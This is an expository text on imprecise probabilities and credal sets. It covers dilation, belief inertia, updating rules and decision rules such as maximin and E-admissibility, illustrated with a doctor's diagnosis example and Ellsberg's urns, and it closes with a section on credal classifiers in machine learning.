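The switch results from acting on a single favourite prior. If the agent averaged her priors by her confidence in them, the probability of p would be about 0.52 both before and after. If she kept both priors in a credal set, her interval for p would be 1/2 to 2/3 throughout. The switch also depends on how many extensions she distinguishes, a weakness shared with the principle of indifference. So the model shows how a small doubt could make someone abandon a prior, but it gives her no good reason to. The more useful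 lesson is that someone who already doubts her prior can represent that doubt in her credal set from the start, so that a discovery need not cause a sudden jump.

### When old credences should widen

The doctor may have up to three reasons to widen her old credences: the parasite hypothesis takes some of their probability, changes what her evidence supports, and makes her distrust the thinking behind her first list. These effects add up. Suppose that thinking of a parasite reminds her to ask about travel, which would make typhoid, a bacterial disease, more likely. She now gives a virus between 0.5 and 0.6 of the probability that doesn't go to the parasite. If she also distrusts how she first compared viral and bacterial causes, she widens that range to between 0.4 and 0.7.

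| What she takes into account | Virus | Bacterium | Odds of virus to bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original list | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3:2 |
| The parasite's share of the probability | 0.36 to 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.38 | 3:2 |
| Possible travel as well | 0.30 to 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.475 | 1:1 to 3:2 |
| Distrust of her first comparison as well | 0.24 to 0.665 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 2:3 to 7:3 |

Lost probability is the easiest reason to justify, because it follows from arithmetic. It applies whenever the new hypothesis excludes the old ones, has an imprecise probability and isn't already covered by a reserve. If the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay fixed, the width of each one's interval is its old credence times the width of the new hypothesis's interval. For the virus, that is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. Credences about unrelated matters don't change. The doctor's credence that a fair coin will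 land heads stays at exactly 0.5, because the coin is equally likely to land heads whether the patient has a parasite or a virus.

Evidential relevance requires a specific connection, such as the one between parasites, travel and typhoid. Such a connection usually favours one old hypothesis over another, so it shifts the odds. It widens the range of odds only if the doctor is unsure how large the shift should be. If she learns from the patient that he hasn't been abroad, she can undo the widening it caused. She shouldn't widen the range merely because some unknown connection might exist, since one might exist between almost any two hypotheses.

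Distrust needs the most care, because everyone forms all their beliefs without having thought of everything. If each discovery were a reason to distrust every earlier judgement, no judgement would stay settled for long. Pettigrew allows that a sceptical hypothesis, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, can shake all of a person's beliefs at once, but few discoveries are like that. His description of how trust tends to fail suggests a test. The doctor can ask whether she would have given a virus and a bacterium different odds if the parasite had been on her list from the start. She probably wouldn't have if her odds of three to two came from 120 viral and 80 bacterial diagnoses, but she may well have if she reached them by quickly comparing the only two causes that came to mind.

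How much she should distrust her list also depends on how surprising the omission is. If her hospital's first lists leave out the final diagnosis in 30 cases out of 200, one more omission is roughly what she should expect. If she had thought this happened once in a thousand cases, she has reason to reconsider how complete her lists are. Even then, the omission bears most directly on how much credence she should reserve for causes still missing from her list. A larger reserve would lower her credences in a virus, a bacterium and a parasite together. She would need some further sign that she had compared a virus and a bacterium badly to justify making the odds between them less precise.

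## Updating on evidence, dilation and failure to learn

Now that the doctor has an interval for the parasite, she can order a test. Suppose that the test is positive with probability 0.9 if the patient has a parasite and 0.1 if he doesn't. The standard way to revise a credal set is prior-by-prior updating, in which she conditions every function in the set on the result by Bayes' rule and keeps all the revised functions. If a function gives the parasite a probability of x before the test, a positive result changes it to

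0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)).

This is about 0.32 when x is 0.05 and 0.86 when x is 0.4, so a positive result moves her interval from 0.05–0.4 to 0.32–0.86. A negative result would instead move it to 0.006–0.07.

The positive result makes a parasite much more likely, but it also increases the width of the interval from 0.35 to 0.54. It multiplies the odds of a parasite by nine under every function, so the highest odds in the set stay about 12.7 times the lowest. The interval widens because that ratio covers a wider range of probabilities in the middle of the scale than near 0 or 1. If a second test with independent errors is also positive, the interval narrows to 0.81–0.98.

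### Dilation

In other cases, the interval dilates, meaning that whichever answer to a question you receive, the new interval extends beyond the old one at both ends. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) made the first systematic study of this effect in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

Suppose you have just thought of a hypothesis X and give it an interval of 0.1 to 0.8. Someone who knows whether X is true tosses a fair coin, which has nothing to do with X, and hides the result. Write H for heads. They then truthfully tell you either "H if and only if X" or "H if and only if not X". Take a function that gives X a probability of x:

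- The first announcement is true if H and X are both true, which has probability 0.5x, or both false, which has probability 0.5(1 − x). These add up to 0.5.
- After the first announcement, the probability of heads is therefore 0.5x / 0.5 = x.
- After the second, it is 0.5(1 − x) / 0.5 = 1 − x.

Your credence in heads was exactly 0.5, but it dilates to the range 0.1–0.8 after the first announcement and 0.2–0.9 after the second.

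This doesn't happen if the interval for X lies entirely below 0.5. If X is the doctor's parasite, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.4, her credence in heads moves to 0.05–0.4 after the first announcement and 0.6–0.95 after the second. Her credence becomes imprecise, but it also shifts clearly down in the first case and up in the second.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems explain the difference. An interval can dilate only if each answer is evidence for the hypothesis on some functions in the set and evidence against it on others. If the lowest probability after an answer is below every earlier probability, any function that gives that value must have moved down, and likewise any function that gives a new highest value must have moved up. When the probability of X runs from 0.1 to 0.8, "H if and only if X" is evidence against heads on functions that put X below 0.5 and evidence for heads on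 functions that put it above 0.5. When the probability of X runs from 0.05 to 0.4, it is evidence against heads on every function, so the interval cannot dilate.

### Why new hypotheses invite dilation

People often don't know which way the evidence points when a hypothesis is new. Suppose the doctor knows that 30 per cent of feverish patients without parasites have a rash, but has no idea whether parasites make a rash more or less likely. She allows any rash rate from 10 to 60 per cent for patients with parasites, and combines each rate with each of her starting probabilities. If the patient has a rash, her interval for a parasite becomes 0.02 to 0.57. If he doesn't, it becomes 0.03 to 0.46. Both intervals are wider than her starting interval of 0.05 to 0.4 at both ends, so she can foresee that checking his skin will leave her less sure about the parasite.

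If she then reads that at least 40 per cent of patients with parasites have a rash, the dilation disappears. A rash now gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.57, and no rash gives 0.03 to 0.36. She still doesn't know the exact rate, but she knows that a rash is evidence for a parasite.

Even a well-founded old credence can dilate if its link to something new is unknown. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, while the probability that both do can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If you learn that the second toss landed heads, or that it landed tails, your credence in heads on the first becomes the whole range from 0 to 1.

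However, Pedersen and Wheeler point out that learning about one event can't dilate your credence in another if you know the two are independent, meaning that they are independent under every function in your set. The doctor can therefore ignore the colour of the patient's car, since a lack of records linking car colour to parasites is no reason to include functions on which the two are correlated.

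### Should the coin stay at one half?

Roger White regards the coin case as a decisive objection to imprecise credences. In his version, you know nothing about X, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1, and either announcement spreads your credence in heads over the same range. White finds this absurd for two reasons. First, you know that the coin is fair, and it is hard to see how you could learn anything about it from being told that it matches something you know nothing about. Second, you know beforehand what your credence will be. According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, if you know what credence you will rationally hold once you have more evidence, you should hold it now. So you should already have a credence of 0 to 1 in heads before any announcement, even though you know the coin is fair.

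James Joyce replies to the first point by saying that the announcement is "highly evidentially relevant" to heads (quoted in Pedersen and Wheeler). You don't know whether it favours heads or tails, but that doesn't make it independent of the coin. This seems right. Once you know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, you must give heads and X the same credence. If your credence in heads stayed at 0.5, your credence in X would have to move to 0.5, whichever announcement you heard. You could then get a precise credence in any hypothesis by having someone toss a coin and tell you whether "the coin landed heads" and the hypothesis have the same truth value, which is much stranger than dilation.

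Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They distinguish several kinds of independence that coincide for a single probability function but not for a set. For example, one event is irrelevant to another if learning whether it occurred leaves the other's interval unchanged. With sets, A can be irrelevant to B even though B is relevant to A. They construct a model in which, as White thinks, the announcement is irrelevant to the coin, but, as Joyce thinks, the two are not independent. They have to require that heads has probability 0.5 given the announcement. Starting with an independent coin and an imprecise X and updating each function doesn't produce their model, because each function's probability of heads then becomes its probability for X.

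They also argue that keeping heads at 0.5 is safe in practice. Suppose X is "a second coin, of unknown bias, lands heads", and you bet at even odds on how the fair coin landed whenever the two coins match. If you guess by tossing another fair coin, your expected loss is zero, whatever the bias. But this shows only that guessing at random is safe, and they acknowledge that it is also safe in Walley's two-toss example, where they think your credence should dilate.

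The second point, about Reflection, is harder to answer. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must either give a good reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's case. One reason to reject Reflection for whole intervals is that each credence function satisfies it separately. A function that gives heads a credence of x after one announcement gives it 1 − x after the other, for example 0.1 and 0.9. The announcements are equally likely, so the expected credence is 0.5, which is the function's current credence in heads. You foresee the same interval after either announcement only because different functions supply its ends, so no single function gives you a reason to change your credence now.

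### Dilation without numbers

Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a similar problem arises for people who have no numerical credences, only judgements such as "I am at least as confident in p as in q". They assume that these judgements are transitive and meet a few other minimal conditions. They also use two further rules:

- After learning E, you are at least as confident in p as in q exactly when you were already at least as confident in "E and p" as in "E and q".
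- If you are at least as confident in "p but not q" as in "q but not p", you are at least as confident in p as in q.

Suppose you are equally confident in heads and tails, but make no comparison between X and not-X because you have no evidence about them. You then learn "heads if and only if X". If you were still equally confident in heads and tails, then by the first rule you must already have been equally confident in "heads and X" and "tails and not-X". These are the same as "heads but not not-X" and "not-X but not heads", so by the second rule you were equally confident in heads and not-X. Similar reasoning shows that you were equally confident in tails and X. Since you were also equally confident in heads and tails, you must have been equally confident in X and not-X, which contradicts the assumption that you made no comparison between them. So after learning "heads if and only if X",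 you can no longer be equally confident in heads and tails. The same argument applies if you learn "heads if and only if not-X" instead.

Dropping the second rule doesn't help much. Eva and Stern show that if your judgement about the coin then survives the announcement, you lose it when you learn whether X is true. They see three serious ways to avoid this: ignore the known chance of heads, compare X with not-X after all, or stop deferring to your better-informed future self. They do not choose between them.

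So White's objection applies to anyone who distinguishes suspending judgement from being equally confident, not just to people who use credal sets. This won't trouble someone who would give X a credence of 0.5. But for those who think the evidence supports no such comparison, the third option seems the least objectionable, since each function in a credal set already satisfies Reflection.

### Belief inertia

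Dilation makes a credence less precise, whereas belief inertia prevents it from becoming more precise. Suppose the doctor's initial credence in the parasite had covered the whole range from 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints. Ten positive tests with independent errors multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A function that started at one in 3.5 billion is now at about 0.5, and one that started a hundred times lower is at about 0.01. However many positive results she gets, for every value between 0 and 1 there is a function that started low enough to end up there, so her interval never changes.

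Joyce accepts this result for a coin of unknown bias, arguing that if you know nothing about the bias, you also don't know how past tosses should change your opinion. Rinard argued in 2013 that the full range is unacceptable because it prevents learning in such cases and conflicts with obvious comparisons. You should be more confident of drawing a green marble from an urn that holds only green marbles than from one with an unknown mixture. But if your interval for the second urn includes 1, some credence function in your set gives green the same probability for both urns.

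Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem affects nearly every proposition for anyone whose set of credence functions includes all those compatible with their evidence. Before you have any evidence, you can rule out few functions. You should match your credences to known chances, but that restricts your credence in rain only once you know something about the chance of rain. Knowing that a coin is symmetrical helps only if you also know that its size and the time of day don't affect the chance of heads, and your credence in any theory that says so starts at the full range. You can't narrow your range by deferring to experts either, unless you can first establish that they are experts. Vallinder concludes that your credence in every proposition stays at the full range unless your evidence logically settles whether it is true.

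This is a strong argument against requiring the widest possible set, but it doesn't apply to the doctor, who has already excluded some functions by judgement.

### Excluding extreme priors

The obvious remedy for inertia, as with error-prone observations in Walley's model, is to exclude the extreme probability functions at the start. This works well when there is one hypothesis and the doctor knows how accurate the test is. If her probabilities for the hypothesis initially range from 0.001 to 0.999, five positive results raise the lower one to about 0.98.

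It works less well when she has to learn an unknown rate. Joyce mentions two restrictions that might help with the coin of unknown bias, though he doesn't endorse them. One keeps every function's initial probability of heads within a narrower interval, such as 0.1 to 0.9. The other requires every function to give some probability to every range of biases. Vallinder proves that these are not enough, because a function can satisfy both and still respond very slowly to evidence. Suppose you see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One permitted prior is equivalent to having seen 6,000 earlier tosses with 5,100 heads. Its initial probability of heads is 0.85, and after the real tosses it is still 0.8. Other priors of this kind can give any probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9 after the same tosses.

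Limiting the total number of imaginary tosses in each prior helps you learn. Walley's model fixes this total in advance. If no prior counts for more than 100 tosses, your interval after 500 heads in 1,000 is 0.45 to 0.55. You have to choose the limit by judgement, as with Walley's s. Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if each prior had to keep its imaginary heads and tails within a fixed ratio of each other. This can't be right, since 5,100 heads and 900 tails are within a ratio of nine to one.

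### Dropping functions that predicted badly

People can also let the evidence remove functions from the set. Under maximum-likelihood updating, you keep only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability, then apply Bayes' rule to them. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2015) proposes a compromise between this and prior-by-prior updating. You choose a threshold from 0 to 1 and keep each function that gave the evidence at least that fraction of the highest probability. A threshold of 0 keeps every function, and a threshold of 1 is maximum-likelihood updating. Kovach also allows the threshold to vary with the evidence, so you can drop functions less readily when a source is unreliable.

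In the doctor's case, a function that gives the parasite a probability of x gives a positive result a probability of 0.1 + 0.8x. One positive test has the following effects:

| Rule | Starting from 0.05 to 0.4 | Starting from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0.32 to 0.86 | 0 to 1 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.59 to 0.86 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Maximum-likelihood | 0.86 | 1 |

Both selective rules overcome inertia, but they move credences too far. A doctor who began with no opinion becomes nearly or completely certain after one test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. This happens because the result counts twice, first in favour of the functions that made a parasite likely and then in favour of a parasite under each of those functions.

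A lower threshold is less extreme, but the result can depend on how the evidence is grouped. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, a doctor who starts with an interval of 0 to 1 drops nothing after one positive test, because the lowest probability of a positive result, 0.1, is more than a tenth of the highest, 0.9. If she considers the tests one at a time, she never drops anything, however many are positive. But if she considers two positive tests together, her interval becomes 0.89 to 1. Kovach proves that only a threshold of 0 guarantees that the order and grouping of the evidence make no difference. Halpern and Leung's weights avoid this problem because each function's weight reflects how well it has predicted all the evidence so far.

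None of these rules prevents dilation in the coin case. Every function gives each announcement a probability of exactly 0.5, so no function has predicted worse than any other.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

I. J. Good proved that a person with a single prior who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. She could always ignore the evidence and choose as she would have without it, so being able to respond to it cannot lower her expected utility. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with this result.

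Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, gives an example based on White's coin. You can take a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Before any announcement, its expected value is $5, so you would take it. Suppose your interval for X is 0.1 to 0.8. After "H if and only if X", the bet's expected value ranges from −$71 to $62, and after the opposite announcement it ranges from −$52 to $81. In either case, some functions favour the bet and others favour refusing it. Maximality permits any option unless some alternative is better under every function, so if you follow it, you may refuse the bet. Since you can foresee this, you may also pay a small sum to bet now without hearing the announcement. If you instead always choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, you will refuse the bet after either announcement, so you should be willing to pay up to $5 to avoid hearing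 the announcement.

If you could choose by any single function throughout, Good's theorem would apply, and learning would be worth at least as much as betting now. With x at 0.8, you would bet only after the first announcement and expect to gain $31. With x at 0.1, you would bet only after the second and expect to gain $40.50. But the best response to the same announcement is to bet under one function and refuse under the other, and the rules for choosing after you hear it may lead you to refuse the bet whichever announcement you hear.

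According to Molinari, Bradley and Steele show that free learning is always permissible under a version of maximality for sequences of choices, although paying to avoid it may be permissible too. Molinari adds that people with credal sets can value evidence in another sense, by treating their better-informed selves as experts, and proposes principles of deference weaker than Reflection that such people always satisfy. These results answer the objection that people with credal sets must be hostile to evidence. But someone in the coin case who listens to the announcement and then refuses the bet still gives up an expected $5, and other philosophers have used the same kind of announcement to construct trades that end in a sure loss.

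## Decision rules for sets of probabilities

The doctor has to treat her patient even if her credence in a parasite stays imprecise. Suppose she has no test, her interval is still 0.05 to 0.4, and she can choose among four treatments. The standard treatment works well against viruses and bacteria but makes a parasitic infection worse. A broad treatment works moderately well whatever the cause. A mixed treatment adds a weak parasite drug to the standard one, and the fourth treats only parasites. The table gives each treatment an illustrative utility, a number that measures how good the result is. If c is the probability of a parasite, the standard treatment has an expected utility of 10(1 − c) − 10c = 10 − 20c, which falls from 9 to 2 as c rises from 0.05 to 0.4.

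| Treatment | Utility without a parasite | Utility with a parasite | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −10 | 2 to 9 |
| Broad | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixed | 8 | −4 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
| Parasite-only | −2 | 10 | −1.4 to 2.8 |

A doctor with a single probability would choose the standard treatment if c were below 0.2 and the broad one if it were above. This doctor's interval includes values on both sides of 0.2, so she needs another rule. Every rule discussed here rejects the parasite-only treatment, because even its highest expected utility, 2.8, is below the broad treatment's 6. If her interval were 0.05 to 0.1, every rule would choose the standard treatment, because its expected utility would be at least 8 and no other treatment's could exceed 7.4.

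### Levi's rule and Walley's rule

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the set, and holds that only E-admissible options are permissible. The standard and broad treatments are both E-admissible. The mixed treatment is not, because although it is better than the broad one when c is below 1/6 and better than the standard one when c is above 1/4, it is never better than both.

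Walley's rule, maximality, also permits the mixed treatment, because no single alternative beats it under every function.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an argument against maximality that applies to the doctor's choice. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between the standard and broad treatments, her average utility is 8 if there is no parasite and −2 if there is one, while the mixed treatment gives 8 and −4. The coin toss is therefore better under every function in her set. This argument doesn't work against an E-admissible option, because under the function that ranks it first, no random choice among the others can do better.

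Walley points out that the two rules agree if people can always randomise among their options. Levi replies that they usually can't, and that if every random mixture were always available, nobody would face a choice between just two options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, add that the rules can disagree even with randomisation if the credal set leaves out some of its boundary points.

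Levi also objects that maximality ignores how large the differences in expected utility are. Suppose the mixed treatment's utility were 0.5 higher in both cases. When c is 0.2, its expected utility would be 6.1, against 6 for the standard and broad treatments, so it would become E-admissible. Maximality permits the mixed treatment with or without this improvement. The objection seems strong for anyone who regards each function in the set as a permissible basis for a decision, since none of the functions ranks the original mixed treatment first. But someone who sees the set as a committee might accept a compromise that no member ranks first.

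An even more permissive rule, interval dominance, excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected utility at every probability in this range, but interval dominance permits both because their expected utility intervals overlap.

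The main complaint about all three rules is that they permit too much. A doctor who asks which treatment to prescribe may learn only that two or three are permissible. Levi suggests that people may then use a secondary criterion, such as choosing the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected utility, which would lead the doctor to the broad treatment. On Levi's view, this choice doesn't show that the broad treatment is better overall or turn her imprecise credence into a pessimistic precise one.

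### Worst cases, best cases and regret

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) studies maximin expected utility, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility from the start. Under this rule, the doctor chooses the broad treatment, whose lowest expected utility is 6, compared with 3.2 for the mixed treatment and 2 for the standard one.

Critics find maximin too pessimistic. Suppose the doctor could choose only between the standard and broad treatments, and the broad one had a utility of just 2.1. Maximin would still require it, although the standard treatment would be better for every value of c below 0.395. Maximin can even require an option that is not the best under any function. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. You can bet on it or against it for a prize of 1, or take 0.4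 for certain. Maximin requires taking the 0.4, although under every function one of the bets is worth at least 0.5.

Maximax has the opposite flaw. It selects the option with the highest maximum expected utility, here the standard treatment at 9, regardless of how badly that option might turn out.

A compromise between maximax and maximin, usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each treatment by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. If w is the weight on the lowest, the standard treatment scores 9 − 7w, the mixed one 7.4 − 4.2w and the broad one 6. The rule chooses the standard treatment, as maximax does, when w is below about 0.43, and the broad one, as maximin does, when w is above that. It never chooses the mixed treatment. For these three treatments, the scores equal the expected utilities of a doctor whose single probability for a parasite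 is 0.05 + 0.35w. The doctor used a set because she couldn't justify a single probability, and she may find a single weight just as hard to justify.

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler credit to Savage in its original form, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For each function in the set, a treatment's regret is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best treatment. The standard treatment's largest regret is 4, when c is 0.4 and the broad treatment is best. The broad treatment's largest regret is 3, when c is 0.05 and the standard treatment is best. The mixed treatment's largest regret is 2.8, so minimax regret selects it, although E-admissibility excludes it.

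This choice depends on the exact interval and on how regret is measured. If the doctor's interval ended at 0.42, the mixed treatment's largest regret would be 3.04, and the rule would choose the broad treatment. It would also choose the broad treatment if she measured regret as Halpern and Leung do, by comparing each treatment with the best result in each case and then taking the expectation. The best result is 10 with or without a parasite, so regret in this sense is 10 minus expected utility, and minimising the largest regret is equivalent to maximin.

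Under minimax regret, the best option also depends on which other options are available. The next table shows what happens if the pharmacy runs out of the standard treatment.

| Rule | All four treatments available | No standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Standard or broad | Broad or mixed |
| Maximality | Standard, broad or mixed | Broad or mixed |
| Maximin | Broad | Broad |
| Maximax | Standard | Mixed |
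| Minimax regret | Mixed | Broad |

A doctor who follows minimax regret would switch from the mixed treatment to the broad one if the standard treatment became unavailable, even though she wasn't going to use it. This is especially awkward for someone with limited awareness. A doctor who had overlooked the standard treatment would choose the broad one, then switch to the mixed one when she remembered the standard treatment, which she still wouldn't choose.

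E-admissibility depends on the menu in a different way. It permits the mixed treatment when the only alternative is either the standard treatment or the broad one, but not when both are available. Levi's secondary criterion adds a further oddity. Suppose you know nothing about the probability of an event, and can bet on it, bet against it, or decline to bet. Each bet wins $55 or loses $45. Declining is not E-admissible, because under every probability function at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more. The two bets have the same minimum expected value, so you may take either. But if someone withdraws one of them, declining becomes E-admissible, and the secondary criterion requires you to decline. Levi accepts such results because he thinks people with imprecise credences have no overall ranking for their choices to reveal.

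### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's urns illustrate the attitudes to ambiguity behind these rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler start with a version that has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion. You choose an urn and name a colour, and you win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they name but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability function fits these preferences, because it would have to give both colours in urn B a probability below 0.5. If a set of functions gives black in urn B probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour from that urn has a minimum expected value of $30, compared with $50 for urn A. Maximin therefore explains the preference for urn A as ambiguity aversion.

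Gilboa and Schmeidler derive maximin from axioms about preferences. The most distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on for urn B. Your chance of winning is then 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50, although under maximin each bet alone is worth $30.

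The usual independence axiom rules this out, because it requires preferences to stay the same when you mix both options with any third one. Gilboa and Schmeidler require preferences to stay the same only when the third option has the same value in every state, and so can't serve as a hedge. Together with more standard conditions, their axioms imply that you choose by maximin over some set of priors. But people who use credal sets to represent incomparability would reject one of those conditions, that you can rank every pair of options.

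In the three-colour urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, the popular choices are red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The rules treat these choices differently:

- Maximin requires both of them. The minimum probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".
- Maximax requires the opposite choices.
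- Minimax regret is neutral, because in each pair either bet can fall behind the other by at most 1/3.
- E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet in each pair. They allow the popular choices but don't explain why people prefer them. Levi's secondary criterion would supply the explanation.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that such choices are deliberate and follow a specifiable rule, even though no assignment of probabilities fits them. They are common in experiments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some studies that found them rarer than people usually assume. Even if everyone made them, that would show only that people dislike ambiguity. The doctor would still need a reason to share that attitude when she treats a patient.

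### Can permissibility be indeterminate?

The rules so far assume that each treatment is either permissible or impermissible. Rinard rejects this assumption and applies the supervaluationist theory of vagueness to choice. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible under every function. If it is permissible under some functions and impermissible under others, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

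On this view, the mixed and parasite-only treatments are determinately impermissible, and the status of the standard and broad ones is indeterminate. But it is determinate that at least one of those two is permissible, because every function permits one or the other. Rinard rejects the same treatments as Levi but doesn't say that the doctor may choose either of the other two. This fits the idea that the doctor's credence is vague, though it gives her even less guidance than Levi's rule.

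Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that the theories of Rinard, Sarah Moss and Rohan Sud can't accommodate ambiguity aversion. On Moss's theory, people identify with one probability function in their set, act on it, and rarely switch to another. On Sud's theory, people should avoid, when they can, any act that belongs to a sequence of choices no function in the set supports. All three theories handle a well-known problem about bets offered one after another based on whether some single function supports the whole series.

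Bradley's counterexample uses two draws from the three-colour urn, with the first ball returned before the second draw. You choose between red and black for the first draw. Before seeing the result, you choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" for the second. Ambiguity-averse people would choose red and then "black or yellow". But any function that gives red a higher probability than black also gives "red or yellow" a higher probability than "black or yellow". Rinard's theory therefore makes the pair of choices determinately impermissible, and Sud's excludes it too. Moss's theory could permit it only if people switched functions between the choices, and she doesn't think they do so systematically.

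One function gives black a probability of exactly 1/3. Under it, the two options in each choice have equal expected utility, so the popular choices are permitted. Bradley replies that ambiguity-averse people would still choose red if the prize for black were slightly higher, even though black would then have the higher expected utility under this function.

A defender of the three theories could deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley thinks this would weaken the case for imprecise credences, since the popular choices in Ellsberg's problem are a common argument for them. It would for people who rely on that argument, but the doctor adopted a set because her evidence didn't justify a single number, so she can reject those choices and keep her reason for imprecision. Maximin does accommodate the popular choices, but Bradley considers it too precise because it ranks all the options,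 leaving no room to suspend judgement about which is better.

### When the outcomes are unknown too

All these rules need a utility for every possible result. If a treatment might have an effect that nobody has imagined, the doctor doesn't know how good or bad that effect would be, so she is missing a utility as well as a probability.

Karni and Vierø give "none of the above" its own utility, which reflects whether a person meets the unknown with fear or excitement. They want to infer this utility from choices, but it is hard to offer someone an unknown result, because everything that happens may already be familiar. They therefore consider options that promise an unknown result only in states where one occurs. Preferences among these options, together with the other axioms, give the unknown a single utility. A lower utility represents a more fearful person, who will act more boldly if she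 thinks she is unlikely to meet anything unknown.

A single utility for an unimagined effect may be as hard to justify as a single probability. According to Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, a utility can be imprecise because a person lacks experience, and reflection can't make up for that lack. Levi's framework allows for this by using a set of permissible utility functions alongside the set of probability functions. An option is E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility under at least one permissible pair of a probability function and a utility function.

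Suppose the broad treatment is a new drug with a 0.05 chance of an unimagined effect whose utility is u. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05u, or 5.7 + 0.05u. If u could be anything from −100 to 10, this ranges from 0.7 to 6.2. Maximin now selects the mixed treatment, and would select the broad one again only if the doctor could rule out values of u below −50. The mixed treatment also becomes E-admissible, since it is best when c is 0.3 and u is −100, for example.

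If every treatment had the same chance of the same unimagined effect, u would not affect how they rank under any one probability function. Only interval dominance could then give a different result, because it compares the treatments' whole ranges. The doctor therefore needs some view about how the treatments differ in their possible unexpected effects. If she thinks only the new drug could have such an effect, and she can't set a lower limit on u, maximin will reject the drug however small the chance of the effect.

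## Credal sets in machine learning

The doctor set her intervals by judgement, but a computer can also derive credal sets from data. In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. For example, it might sort images of blood cells by cell type. Most classifiers output one probability distribution over the classes, but some output a set of distributions. An early example is Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier, which builds on Walley's model. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), such classifiers cope better with small samples. Recent versions mostly use neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights to fit the examples.

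### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.5 of showing a cat and 0.5 of showing a dog. The image may be so blurred that nobody could do better. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains however many examples the classifier is trained on. Or the image may be sharp but unlike most of the training examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the right model. More data can reduce it. A single distribution gives 0.5 in both cases, while a credal set might give "cat" 0.48 to 0.52 in the first and 0.1 to 0.9 in the second.

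Bayesian neural networks draw the same distinction by putting a probability distribution over models, much as Carr's person with a precise credence can be unsure of a coin's bias. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, object that this requires a prior, which can strongly affect the result. They argue that a set represents ignorance better because it only separates plausible models from implausible ones.

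### Four ways to build the set

The simplest method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and take the range of their answers. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate it with three weather forecasts:

| Forecaster | Rain | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
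| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Range | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The credal set contains every distribution that stays within all three ranges, which includes more than the forecasts and their mixtures. For example, it includes 0.1 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.3 for cloud, although the only forecaster who gave sun 0.6 gave rain 0.2.

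Networks that differ only in their starting weights may all make the same mistake. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) therefore train each network for a different degree of mismatch between training data and future data. One network learns only from the hardest half of each batch of examples, another from the whole batch, and the rest from fractions in between.

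A second method represents imprecision within a single network. In *CreINNs*, by Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024), each weight is an interval instead of a number, and the network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class.

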